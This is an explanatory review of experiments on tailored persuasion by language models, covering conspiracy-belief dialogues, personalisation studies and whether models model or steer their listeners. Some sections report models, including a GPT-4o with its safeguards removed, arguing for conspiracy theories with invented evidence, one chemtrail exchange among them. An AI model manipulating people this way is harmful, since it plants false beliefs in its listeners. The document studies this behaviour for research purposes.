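# Tailored persuasion by language models: do they model and steer the listener?

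## What persuasion experiments measure, and three ways to read the persuader

Tailored persuasion by language models is the use of AI text systems to change what people believe or choose, with arguments fitted to the individual. Researchers have run many experiments on it since 2023, mostly about politics, but also about conspiracy theories, purchases and gifts to charity. There is no longer serious doubt that these systems can change opinions, but what happens inside them is much less clear. A reply that addresses someone's particular worry looks like the work of a speaker who has understood that person and wants to persuade them. It could also be what a system trained on a great deal of human writing produces whenever such a worry appears in the text.

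The listener is the person whose belief or choice the persuader tries to change. Tailoring means fitting an argument to one listener in any way, including by replying to what she has just typed. Personalisation is narrower because it requires someone to give the system information about the listener beforehand, such as her age, politics or stated attitude.

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a passage continues. Developers then shape how it behaves in conversation, a stage called post-training. To write a reply, the model predicts one short piece of text, adds it to the passage and predicts again. The passage it starts from is called the prompt. It contains the operator's instructions, any facts about the listener and the conversation so far. An instruction to persuade is part of this text too. In an ordinary chat, the model therefore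 has only two sources of information about the listener: the prompt and what it learned in training about people who write similar things.

### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a typical design on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant received a political issue, rated three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and wrote down the reasons for the rating. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to chat with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, read a 200-word model-written message, or join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again. The persuasive chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

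The persuasive effect is the mean second rating in the persuaded group minus the mean second rating in the control group. Suppose three people talk to the persuader and their ratings move from 30, 50 and 70 to 45, 52 and 83. Three others chat about gardening and their ratings move from 35, 50 and 65 to 38, 49 and 69. Both groups start at an average of 50, but the persuaded group ends at 60 and the control group at 52, so the effect is 8 percentage points. The persuaded group's full 10-point rise would overstate the effect, because the control group rose 2 points without any persuasion. The effect is also an average, and individual changes in the persuaded group ranged from 2 to 15 points.

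Real groups rarely start with exactly the same average rating, so researchers correct for the difference with a regression. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, predicted each second rating from the first rating, the issue, the number of conversations the listener had already had, and the group. They also adjusted for differences between individual persuaders and between individual listeners. The coefficient on the group is the persuasive effect, which is roughly how much higher people in the persuasion group rate the issue afterward than control participants who gave the same first rating. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic, which is a stricter comparison than no conversation because it also removes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot.

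Some experiments have no control group. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for it or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. These are changes from before to after, with no control group subtracted, so they are not quite the same quantity as the 8 points in the example. Leaving out the control group was reasonable, because earlier work with the same set-up had found almost no change among people who chatted about something unrelated, and the gap of nearly 26 points between the two groups is still a randomized comparison.

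Studies also measure different outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with human persuaders. Six measured attitudes, one of them also measured an intention, and the seventh counted how often people complied. To combine the results, the meta-analysis divided each difference by the standard deviation (the spread) of the ratings, which gives Hedges' *g*. This puts different scales in the same unit, but it also makes the same change look larger when people's ratings vary less. The rise of 13.6 points on conspiracy beliefs comes to a *g* of 1.19, which is very large, but it implies a spread of only about 11 points, in a study that recruited only people who were unsure. In a sample with a spread of 30 points, the same rise would give a *g* of about 0.45. Percentage points are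 safer to compare, though even they compare well only when the questions and the people are similar.

Listeners may also be telling researchers what they want to hear. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of their listeners, five to ten months after the conversations. The effect of the AI persuaders had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still distinguishable from zero. They argue that a wish to please researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This is a fair argument about the remaining 1.9 points, but it has little bearing on the 11 that disappeared, which may have been real changes of opinion that faded or may have been partly politeness.

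### One exchange, three readings

In this invented example, a city plans to charge £10 for driving in the centre between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. A woman rates her support for the plan at 35, and a model is instructed to argue for it. She writes that she would like cleaner air, but her mother is a nurse on night shifts and there is no bus. The model replies that a nurse who drives in at 9 p.m. and leaves before 7 a.m. would pay nothing, and that the council plans to spend the revenue on night buses. The woman then rates her support at 50.

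According to the *fluent response* reading, the reply fits the text as any good continuation would, and no further explanation is needed. Human writing is full of objections followed by answers, so a model trained on enough of it will answer an objection about cost and night shifts with points about charging hours and night buses.

*Listener modelling* is the stronger claim that the system contains information about what this woman believes and wants (she thinks her mother will have to pay, and she minds), and that its choice of argument depends on that information. The model can be associative or causal, a distinction that *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies to both people and machines. An associative model links cues in the text to arguments that tend to work. A causal model represents that her belief produces her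 opposition and that a new fact could change that belief. There is no sharp line between the weakest associative modelling and fluent response, because a habit of answering worries about cost with exemptions already links a cue to an argument.

*Steering* concerns why the system makes that choice. On this reading, the system mentions the charging hours because it predicts they will raise her rating, and it would have mentioned something else if it had predicted a larger increase from that. This leaves open whether the system has a goal or an intention in any formal sense.

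Modelling the listener and steering her can occur separately, so these readings don't form a scale with steering at the top. A system could steer without any model of this particular woman, if its training had favoured whatever moves the average person. It could also track her beliefs closely just to give a clear and relevant answer, as a good librarian does, without favouring any outcome.

### Where the readings come apart

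In the exchange as told, fluent response, listener modelling and steering all predict the same reply. They diverge when something about the situation changes.

| Change to the exchange | Fluent response | Listener modelling | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden beliefs: she writes only that she is against the charge | The usual arguments for such charges, cleaner air among them | A guess from whatever cues she gives, and a different argument once her reason comes out | A question about her reason, if the answer would change which argument works best |
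| False information: the prompt wrongly states that she worries about local shops | A reply about shops, or about whichever topic dominates the text | A reply about shops at first, then a lasting correction once she mentions her mother | No more about shops once that line fails to move her |
| Failed argument: she answers that her mother's shift ends at eight, so she would pay after all | A plausible rejoinder on the same subject | A reply that takes account of why the argument failed | A switch to whatever now promises most, even if the change of subject is abrupt |
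| Reversed conclusion: the model must argue against the charge | The usual arguments against | The same picture of her, put to the opposite use | Facts picked for the new side, with the free night hours left out |

These tests are most informative when the listener's beliefs are hidden, because the persuader cannot copy the listener's reason from the prompt. Moore and colleagues built a game to test planning theory of mind, the ability to find out another agent's beliefs and desires and plan an intervention on them. o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, won over a programmed listener in 65% of games when the listener's beliefs were shown and in 6% when they were hidden. A persuader that never asks about hidden beliefs is probably not planning around them. It may still be steering the listener, because if the same argument works on nearly everybody, asking would only use up a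 turn.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran an early test of false information on GPT-4, a 2023 model. They gave the model a participant's true demographic and political attributes, incorrect ones, or none, and had it write a single message. Averaged over four issues, messages tailored to true attributes moved people by 4.83 points relative to a control group, those tailored to false attributes by 3.12, and untailored ones by 6.20. The difference between true and false could easily be chance (*p* = 0.152), although it was large on one issue, support for NATO (5.62 points against 0.96). So the model adapted its message to the description in its prompt, which is much less than knowing the person, and on average an accurate description brought no clear gain over a false one. The experiment could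 not show more because a single message gives the persuader no chance to discover that its information is wrong. In a conversation, the listener's own words would contradict the prompt, and the predictions of the three readings would start to differ.

If the persuader changes its argument after the woman rejects it, the change shows very little by itself, because a fluent continuation of a rejection will often concede the point and move on. A better test would compare two rejections in nearly the same words, one from a listener who disbelieves the fact about charging hours and one from a listener who accepts it but doesn't care. A persuader with a causal listener model should defend the fact to the doubter and drop it with the indifferent listener. In the large experiments above, researchers randomised the model, the instructions or the format, but didn't control the listeners' rejections.

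The conspiracy results given earlier came from a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. When Costello and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9, depending on which side the model was told to argue. The models were allowed to lie, and a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so a large average effect does not require a true conclusion. But the result doesn't favour steering over fluent response, because the prompt tells the model which side to argue, and it could follow that instruction without planning how to steer the listener. It would be more useful to compare how the two versions argue with the same listener, checking whether both use the same belief of hers, one to calm her worry and the other to feed it, and what each leaves out.

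### Why the size of an effect cannot decide between them

A persuasive effect is an average across listeners, while the three readings are claims about what caused the persuader's choice of words. Different causes can produce the same average. Moore and colleagues point to several possible causes: memorised arguments, standard rhetorical techniques, or a fact the listener had not met before. A persuader can use any of these without any sense of what the particular listener believes.

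Static messages give an idea of how much such routes can persuade. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5 the gain was 3.60 points, or 52%. By these figures, the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. So roughly two thirds of a conversation's effect remains when the persuader cannot react to the listener. The remaining third is not a clean measure of tailoring, because a nine-minute chat also has room for far more material than 200 words. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found neither customised nor interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their studies were smaller, though, and could have missed a gain of 3 points.

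The comparison with human persuaders also gives reason to doubt that a larger effect means a better model of the listener. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, who shifted listeners by 8.3 points. The AI persuaders beat them by 4.6 points. Debaters undoubtedly form beliefs about what other people think. If effect size tracked the quality of the listener model, the chatbots must have understood these strangers better than the debaters did. That is possible, but the 4.6-point difference is no reason to believe it.

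A system built to steer the listener can persuade less than one not known to steer. In the 2025 experiments, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, wrote at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. A reward model trained to predict how much a reply would change the listener's belief scored them, and the listener saw only the reply with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.76 without this selection step. So the size of the effect doesn't show whether a system steers. Steering in GPT-4o is unproven but can't be ruled out, because its post-training may have favoured replies that people find convincing, and OpenAI has not published the details.

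## Answering a person's own reasons: the conspiracy dialogues

The size of an effect can't distinguish between the three readings, so it helps to look at what information the persuader had. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory, meaning an explanation of events as a secret plot by powerful people. About 60% of them debated their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. The researchers suspected that earlier debunking had failed because it was generic. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may not address either person's reasons.

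### What the listener hands over

Each participant described a conspiracy theory in her own words and the evidence that had convinced her. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a one-sentence statement, and she rated her confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 marked as uncertain. The researchers kept only participants who gave a rating of at least 50.

The survey software then built a prompt containing the statement, her rating and instructions to "very effectively persuade" her to stop believing, with a reply "based on their own reasoning". Her explanation went in as the opening message of the conversation, as if she had just typed it to the chatbot. So the researchers asked for the tailoring and supplied the material for it. The model wrote three replies, with her answers in between, and the conversation took 8.4 minutes on average. The model could not search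 the internet and had no hidden reasoning steps in which to plan. Control participants had a similar chat about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

In the first of two experiments, confidence fell by 16.8 points more among people who debated their theory with the chatbot than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. People who debated their theory lost about 20% of their starting confidence, which is the figure often repeated. One participant, discussing the Illuminati, told the chatbot that this was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense."

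Costello and colleagues contacted the first group again after ten days and two months and found no significant return towards the old ratings. Nearly a third had dropped out by the second follow-up, but the persuaded participants who left had started with about the same confidence as those who stayed.

The dialogue also reduced belief in well-known conspiracy theories that it hadn't covered. Average belief in these theories fell by 3.1 points, while it rose by 1.6 in the control group, and most of the fall remained after two months. A rebuttal of someone's reasons for doubting the official account of the Kennedy assassination contains little about Area 51, so listeners probably did some of the generalising themselves.

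A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from example conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The sample was small but covered eleven kinds of theory. A few participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. Their belief didn't fall on average, but with so few people the estimate is too imprecise to show that the method leaves true beliefs unchanged.

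### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 experiments couldn't show which part of the dialogue reduced belief. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) therefore tested eight versions of the dialogue with 1,290 believers. The original version had 333 participants, and each of the others had between 127 and 164. The figures are average drops in belief from before to after the conversation.

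| Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The model had to inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | Replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants heard that they would debate the AI | 11.9 |
| Open aim | Participants heard that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
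| Abstract statement | The rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants rated the theory before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts clearly differed from the original. The model's messages still rejected people's theory as false, but used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. Of its first messages, 91% included a request to think about people caught up in the events, such as the first responders of 9/11. The earlier abstract of *Just the facts*, based on 1,297 people, described the effect of this version as null. The newer figure of 3.8 points is distinguishable from zero, but this experiment had no control group. In a follow-up experiment with a control group, belief fell by 1.4 points after a chat about something unrelated,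 so the true effect of the factless version may be only two or three points.

The other versions rule out several simpler explanations. Belief fell even when the rated statement left out the listener's evidence, so listeners were not just conceding that one piece of that evidence was wrong. The effect also did not depend on mistaking the AI for a neutral party. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested the role of the messenger more directly by presenting the same kind of system to 955 people as either an AI tool or a human expert, with or without a humanlike tone. They found no significant differences in how far belief fell.

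The inform-only version is the most relevant to steering. In it, the model did much less to build rapport but kept its rebuttals, and it lowered belief about as much as when it was instructed to persuade. An effect of this size therefore did not require an explicit aim to persuade, although the prompt still asked for counterarguments and so determined which side the model argued. The comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the original effect, so a smaller contribution from persuasive intent could easily have gone unnoticed.

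In the follow-up experiment, Costello and colleagues gave 903 believers either a full dialogue with GPT-5.2, a single message from it, or an unrelated chat. The dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points and the single message by 11.8. Adjusted for starting belief and the control group, the message's effect was an estimated 79% of the dialogue's, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Most of the effect can therefore come from one reply, written before the listener has reacted to anything the model says.

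The method also works on beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory and used a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to an unrelated chat. A third group was told only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without any counterargument. The dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this label did, so the label alone accounts for about 4 of the 13 points. People in the third group had at least as much reason to give the answer the researchers wanted, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the difference. About half of the effect remained five weeks later. Among people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews, favourability rose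 by 7.3 points relative to the control group, though the evidence that this lasted was weaker.

### Most listeners still believed

The average listener still kept four fifths of her confidence in the conspiracy theory. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, average confidence after a full dialogue was 65.9, still on the believing side of the scale. In the first 2024 experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. *Just the Facts* reports shares of 16.5% and 23.1% for the original dialogue, counting only people who started above the midpoint.

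Press accounts described these people differently. MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), a press release from the business school where the research began, reported that about one in four had "disavowed" their theory. The Los Angeles Times (2024) wrote that the chatbot had made more than a quarter of people uncertain. A rating below 50 means that someone now thinks the theory is more likely false than true, which is stronger than uncertainty but can be much weaker than disavowal.

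The researchers reply that the evidence moved a meaningful share of committed believers, when according to influential theories it should hardly have moved them. They also point to the size of the effects, 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations in 2024, against an average of 0.16 in a meta-analysis of earlier interventions. They acknowledge that much of that earlier work had a different aim, such as making people resistant to conspiracy theories in general. Including only people who rated their belief at 50 or above also inflates the standardised effect, because their ratings vary less. The comparison therefore overstates the dialogues' advantage, but the change in points is still large enough to counter the claim that facts are useless against conspiracy beliefs.

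It is unclear whether the method would work on the most committed believers. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, the effect in the 2024 paper was 5.8 points. Costello and colleagues also doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

### Stated reasons and unstated ones

Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that earlier debunkers had to guess what people believed, whereas the AI could respond to their specific arguments. This is a good explanation of why the method works, but it also means the AI didn't have to guess what a person believed, which is the part of the task that would have tested whether it models the listener.

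Suppose a participant writes that NASA faked the moon landing because the flag waves in the film. The model claimed in these dialogues that the flag hung from a horizontal rod. It could give that answer by connecting a familiar objection with a familiar reply, without working out whether she distrusts the government or would be embarrassed to change her mind. The argument it chose depended on her reasons, but those were already in the prompt. Both the fluent response reading and the listener modelling reading predict this sensitivity to content.

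The fall in belief suggests that many people will revise a conspiracy belief when someone gives them good facts about it. Many psychologists have argued that conspiracy theories satisfy needs for control, certainty or uniqueness, and that believers use evidence mainly to defend what they already want to believe. If this were the whole story, rebutting the evidence should have achieved little, and a persuader would have had to infer the underlying need to succeed. If good facts are often enough, the persuader's task is easier than that account implies, and success is weaker evidence of what the persuader understands about the listener.

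The model did sometimes go beyond the stated evidence, for example by acknowledging feelings that might lie behind a belief. In *Just the Facts*, GPT-4o rated the model's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasion strategies, which the researchers grouped into five broader types. Each standard deviation increase in factual rebuttal was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, while the association for rapport, which included attention to the listener's feelings, was practically zero. These are correlations, and the remarks about feelings may have been stock phrases rather than guesses about the particular person. Still, there is no evidence here that inferring what the listener thought or felt contributed much to the persuasion.

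One measure in the 2024 study failed. Costello and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to write a petition against each participant's theory, and the participant could then sign it. Crowd workers later judged that only 199 of the 404 petitions opposed the theory. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition for greater government transparency about aliens, which a believer would happily sign. This was a side task for a 2024 model, and a better prompt might have fixed it, but it shows that a text can match the topic a person raised without taking account of what they believe about it.

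Newly formed conspiracy theories are a different test because there is less evidence to give. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 472 believers within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and with 1,042 within days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points relative to an unrelated chat, about half the usual effect. Other participants read a fixed list of the known facts. The dialogue lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than this list did, so the list alone lowered it by little more than one point.

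This is the closest the conspiracy experiments come to comparing tailored with untailored facts, and it suggests that tailoring may matter a good deal. But the list also differed from the dialogue in that it made no argument and gave the reader no one to reply to.

The model's methods also changed with the event. After the attack on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the share of the model's sentences that presented evidence and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in dialogues about classic theories. More sentences urged caution while facts were missing, or asked questions such as "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?" After Kirk's death, when more information was available, the mix was closer to the usual one. The simplest explanation is that the model responded to how much information was available. It may have asked such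 questions to find out what the listener thought, or only as a standard invitation to reflect. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the listener's answer changed the model's next argument.

The dialogues' later effects were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people in the dialogue group were less likely to hold conspiratorial beliefs about the second attempt. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue had no detectable effect on later beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan, but general belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower.

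A more telling experiment would have the model write one rebuttal to a listener's own evidence and another to the evidence of someone else who believes the same theory. If both worked equally well, tailoring the rebuttal to the listener would add little to its effect. The second rebuttal would often fail to address the listener's own evidence, because believers' reasons differ so much. Rabb and colleagues found that, depending on the theory, between 31% and 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one participant. Another version of the experiment could withhold the listener's evidence from the model, which would then have to ask for it or infer it. None of the eight versions in *Just the Facts* withheld the listener's reasons, and Costello and colleagues list personalisation among the things future work should vary.

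### The same method in the other direction

The researchers also decided whether GPT-4o argued for or against a theory. In the experiments with people who were unsure, it raised belief about as much as it lowered it. In an unusually vivid example from Costello and colleagues, one participant initially rated their belief that "the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior" at 49. GPT-4o, instructed to argue for the theory, agreed and supplied invented evidence. The participant began to suggest that the trails affected "more than behavior", and ended by writing that "we need to stand up to people in power". Their rating rose to 99. In a second conversation, GPT-4o corrected the false claims, explaining that the trails we often see are contrails, and the rating fell to 10.

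In both conversations, the model adapted to the same person and the same belief. Its instructions differed, and it found material for either side. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and its swings in belief are far larger than average, but the general pattern holds. In each of the first two experiments, corrections brought average belief below its starting level.

In these experiments, a sentence from the operator was enough to determine whether GPT-4o argued for or against conspiracy theories, and nothing suggests that the model had a stable goal of its own to make people's beliefs more or less accurate. Whether an aim supplied this way can count as the system's own is disputed. Success in both directions is consistent with either steering or fluent response, since human writing contains plenty of arguments for and against conspiracy theories.

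The model doesn't always argue for the side it is assigned. In a third experiment, Costello and colleagues added a requirement to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of arguing against a theory stayed at 11.0 points, while the effect of arguing for it dropped from 11.9 to 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often it drifted into arguing against the theory as it began to set out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. This looks more like text continuing from the facts already stated than a plan to raise the listener's belief. But when the model did comply, it could still raise belief by selecting true statements that pointed to a false conclusion. A model that steers the listener would do this, but so would one that imitates conspiracy literature, which is full of true details placed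 in misleading contexts.

Training can also determine which way a model pushes belief. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told four newer models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to argue for the theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 23.2, 16.1 and 20.9 points. GPT-5.2, given the same instruction, argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14.0 points. This behaviour could come from an aim of its own to leave people with accurate beliefs, or from a narrower habit of rejecting conspiracy claims whoever is listening.

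People who had come to find a theory more plausible were evidently still reluctant to endorse it publicly. The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. The share willing to post against the theory rose by 22 percentage points when the model argued against it, but the share willing to post in favour rose by at most 9 points when the model argued for it, even with models that had raised private belief by 20 points or more.

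## What personal information adds in debates and messages

In the conspiracy dialogues, believers told the model their own reasons for believing. A campaign or advertiser usually has cruder information, such as a person's age, sex and party. To measure what this information adds, researchers have the same model argue the same case to two groups, and include facts about the listener in the prompt for only one group. If the prompts are otherwise identical, the difference in persuasion between the groups is the effect of personalisation. Comparing a personalised model with a human persuader does not isolate this effect, because the model might have been more persuasive than the human even without the information.

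Some experiments add a group that receives messages written for a false profile. A religious conservative aged 60, for example, might get an appeal meant for a secular left-wing student. This control helps because telling a model to tailor a message may also change it in other ways, perhaps by making it warmer or more specific. The model gets the same instruction for true and false profiles, so if messages written for true profiles persuade more, the match between message and listener must be the reason.

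Suppose that, in the city that plans to charge drivers, an argument about clean air raises support by 8 points among parents and 6 among everyone else, while an argument about night buses raises it by 6 points among parents and 7 among everyone else. Half the residents are parents. Without profiles, the best choice is to use the clean air argument with everyone, for an average gain of 7 points. With correct profiles the average gain is 7.5, and with every profile reversed it is 6. Reversed profiles therefore lower the average by twice as much as correct profiles raise it. With two arguments and two equal groups, the loss is never smaller than the gain, because the better single argument always does at least as well as the average of correct and reversed matching. If clean air were the best argument for both groups, even a perfect profile would add nothing.

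### GPT-4 against human debaters

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on personalised conversation. The researchers paired 900 Americans with either another participant or GPT-4 for a ten-minute written debate. Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a side to argue. Participants had four minutes to write an opening argument and three minutes each for a rebuttal and a conclusion. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage.

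In half the debates of each kind, one side had a profile of its opponent, listing gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers marked political orientation as important in GPT-4's prompt and told the model to "astutely use this information" without revealing that it had the profile. The profile could matter more here than in the conspiracy dialogues, because people argued randomly assigned sides and their arguments were a poor guide to what they believed.

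The study measured how far people agreed with their opponent's side after the debate. It had no group without a debate, so most comparisons use an ordinary debate between two humans as the baseline.

| Comparison | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile, against a human without one | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without a profile, against a human without one | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
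| Human with a profile, against a human without one | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 with a profile, against GPT-4 without one | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

Only the last row isolates the effect of giving GPT-4 the profile. The original article reported this effect as significant (*P* = 0.04) and concluded that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the plain version. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fixed a calculation error, which changed the *P* value to 0.07, and withdrew the conclusion. The data are consistent with both no gain and a doubling of the odds.

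The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) had already inferred from an early version of the study that personalisation was "crucial to the model's performance", because GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans only when it had the profile. But effects of similar size can easily produce one significant result and one non-significant result. The inference needed a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the profile, which turned out to be inconclusive.

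Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two prompts differed in more than the profile. The full prompts appear in the working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). Only the personalised prompt told GPT-4 to look for arguments "more likely to persuade and convince" its opponent. The plain prompt asked for a concise debate argument without mentioning persuasion. Some of the 48.7% could therefore come from the extra instruction. A group with false profiles would have helped to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the profile, but the experiment didn't have one.

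Human debaters did not measurably benefit from the same facts. They had to read the profile and decide how to use it within the few minutes allowed for writing, which the researchers acknowledge as a handicap. The corrected article still concludes that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. For that to be true, the profile must have helped GPT-4 more than it helped the humans. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts this difference almost exactly at the usual threshold of significance, so the conclusion is plausible but far from secure.

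### From higher odds to "64% of the time"

The abstract of the 2025 article restates the 81.2% as a more familiar number, reporting that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time in pairs of debates where the AI and the human were not equally persuasive.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 30% of people who debate a human end up agreeing with their opponent. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a chance of 43.7%. Now pick one person at random from each group:

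- In 30.6% of such pairs, only the person who debated GPT-4 ends up agreeing.
- In 16.9%, only the person who debated a human does.
- In the other 52.5%, both agree or neither does.

Excluding ties, GPT-4 wins 30.6 of every 47.5 pairs, or 64.4%. The 30% starting figure is invented, but any other would give the same result, because the result is always 1.812 divided by 2.812. The calculation is exact for a yes-or-no outcome and approximate for a five-point scale.

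The 64% is GPT-4's share of wins among untied pairs, not among all its debates. In this example it wins fewer than a third of all pairs, and more than half are ties. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the ties when it reports that GPT-4 came out ahead of a human "in roughly two-thirds of trials". For GPT-4 with a profile compared with GPT-4 without one, the same formula gives 60% of untied pairs, with an interval from 49% to 69%.

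The movement in opinion was modest too. A simpler analysis put the advantage of personalised GPT-4 over a human opponent at 0.36 on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In the working paper, which covers the first 820 participants, agreement with the opponent rose by 0.14 after debates with personalised GPT-4 and fell by 0.22 after debates between humans. On these figures, more than half of GPT-4's advantage came from people moving away from human opponents. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people convinced themselves of their assigned side, since they wrote their own arguments before reading their opponent's.

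The researchers also divided their 30 topics into three groups by how strongly a separate sample of Americans felt about them. Personalised GPT-4 clearly beat human opponents on topics of low and medium strength. On high-strength topics the estimate was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. This doesn't show that personalisation fails against firm opinions, because each group contained only a third of the debates, the overall figure of 81.2% is well within the interval, and the effect was significant for all three groups in the researchers' preplanned analysis. The working paper's list also oddly classes abortion and the death penalty as low-strength topics and school uniforms as a high-strength one, and the grouping correlated very poorly with how strongly the debaters themselves felt.

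It is also unclear what GPT-4 did with the profile. Its texts had almost the same tone, length, pronouns and reading difficulty with and without one. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profile changed which issues the model raised. *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"* (Dolan, 2025), a report for the news site PsyPost, gives an example in which the argument stresses growth and innovation to Republicans and reducing inequality to Democrats. If that example is typical, GPT-4 was using common knowledge about the two parties and would not have needed to work out anything about the person it was debating.

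### Messages matched to personality or politics

Two earlier papers on written messages, both using models from 2022 or 2023, had reached different results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles. In four studies, as Meguellati and colleagues summarise them, the matched messages outperformed messages that were not personalised. Hackenburg and Margetts, in the experiment with true and false profiles described earlier, found no gain from tailoring political messages to a person's demographics and politics.

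Both results can be right. A writer may be able to tell from someone's personality what kind of appeal they enjoy, but learn little from their age and party about which argument for a particular policy will move them. The choice of outcome may also matter, since people can find a message well pitched without changing their minds. Teeny and Matz responded to the political study in a letter arguing that researchers should ask when personalisation helps, rather than whether it does. This is reasonable advice, but it makes it harder to refute the claim that personalisation helps, because any failure can be attributed to the wrong conditions.

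Some studies of personalised messages don't test whether personalisation makes them work better. Meguellati and colleagues showed 400 people advertisements written for those high in openness or neuroticism, and compared a language model's versions with those of human experts. People preferred the model's version 51.1% of the time, which is practically a tie, so the model could write such advertisements about as well as the experts. Finding out whether matching an advertisement to someone's personality made it work better would require a comparison with a generic advertisement.

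The large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 measured the gain from personalisation in political conversation more precisely, with a pooled estimate of 0.43 points. If the gain is about that size, a study with 50 or 150 debates in each group is very unlikely to detect it, and any statistically significant gain it reports is probably an overestimate.

### Appeals written for somebody else

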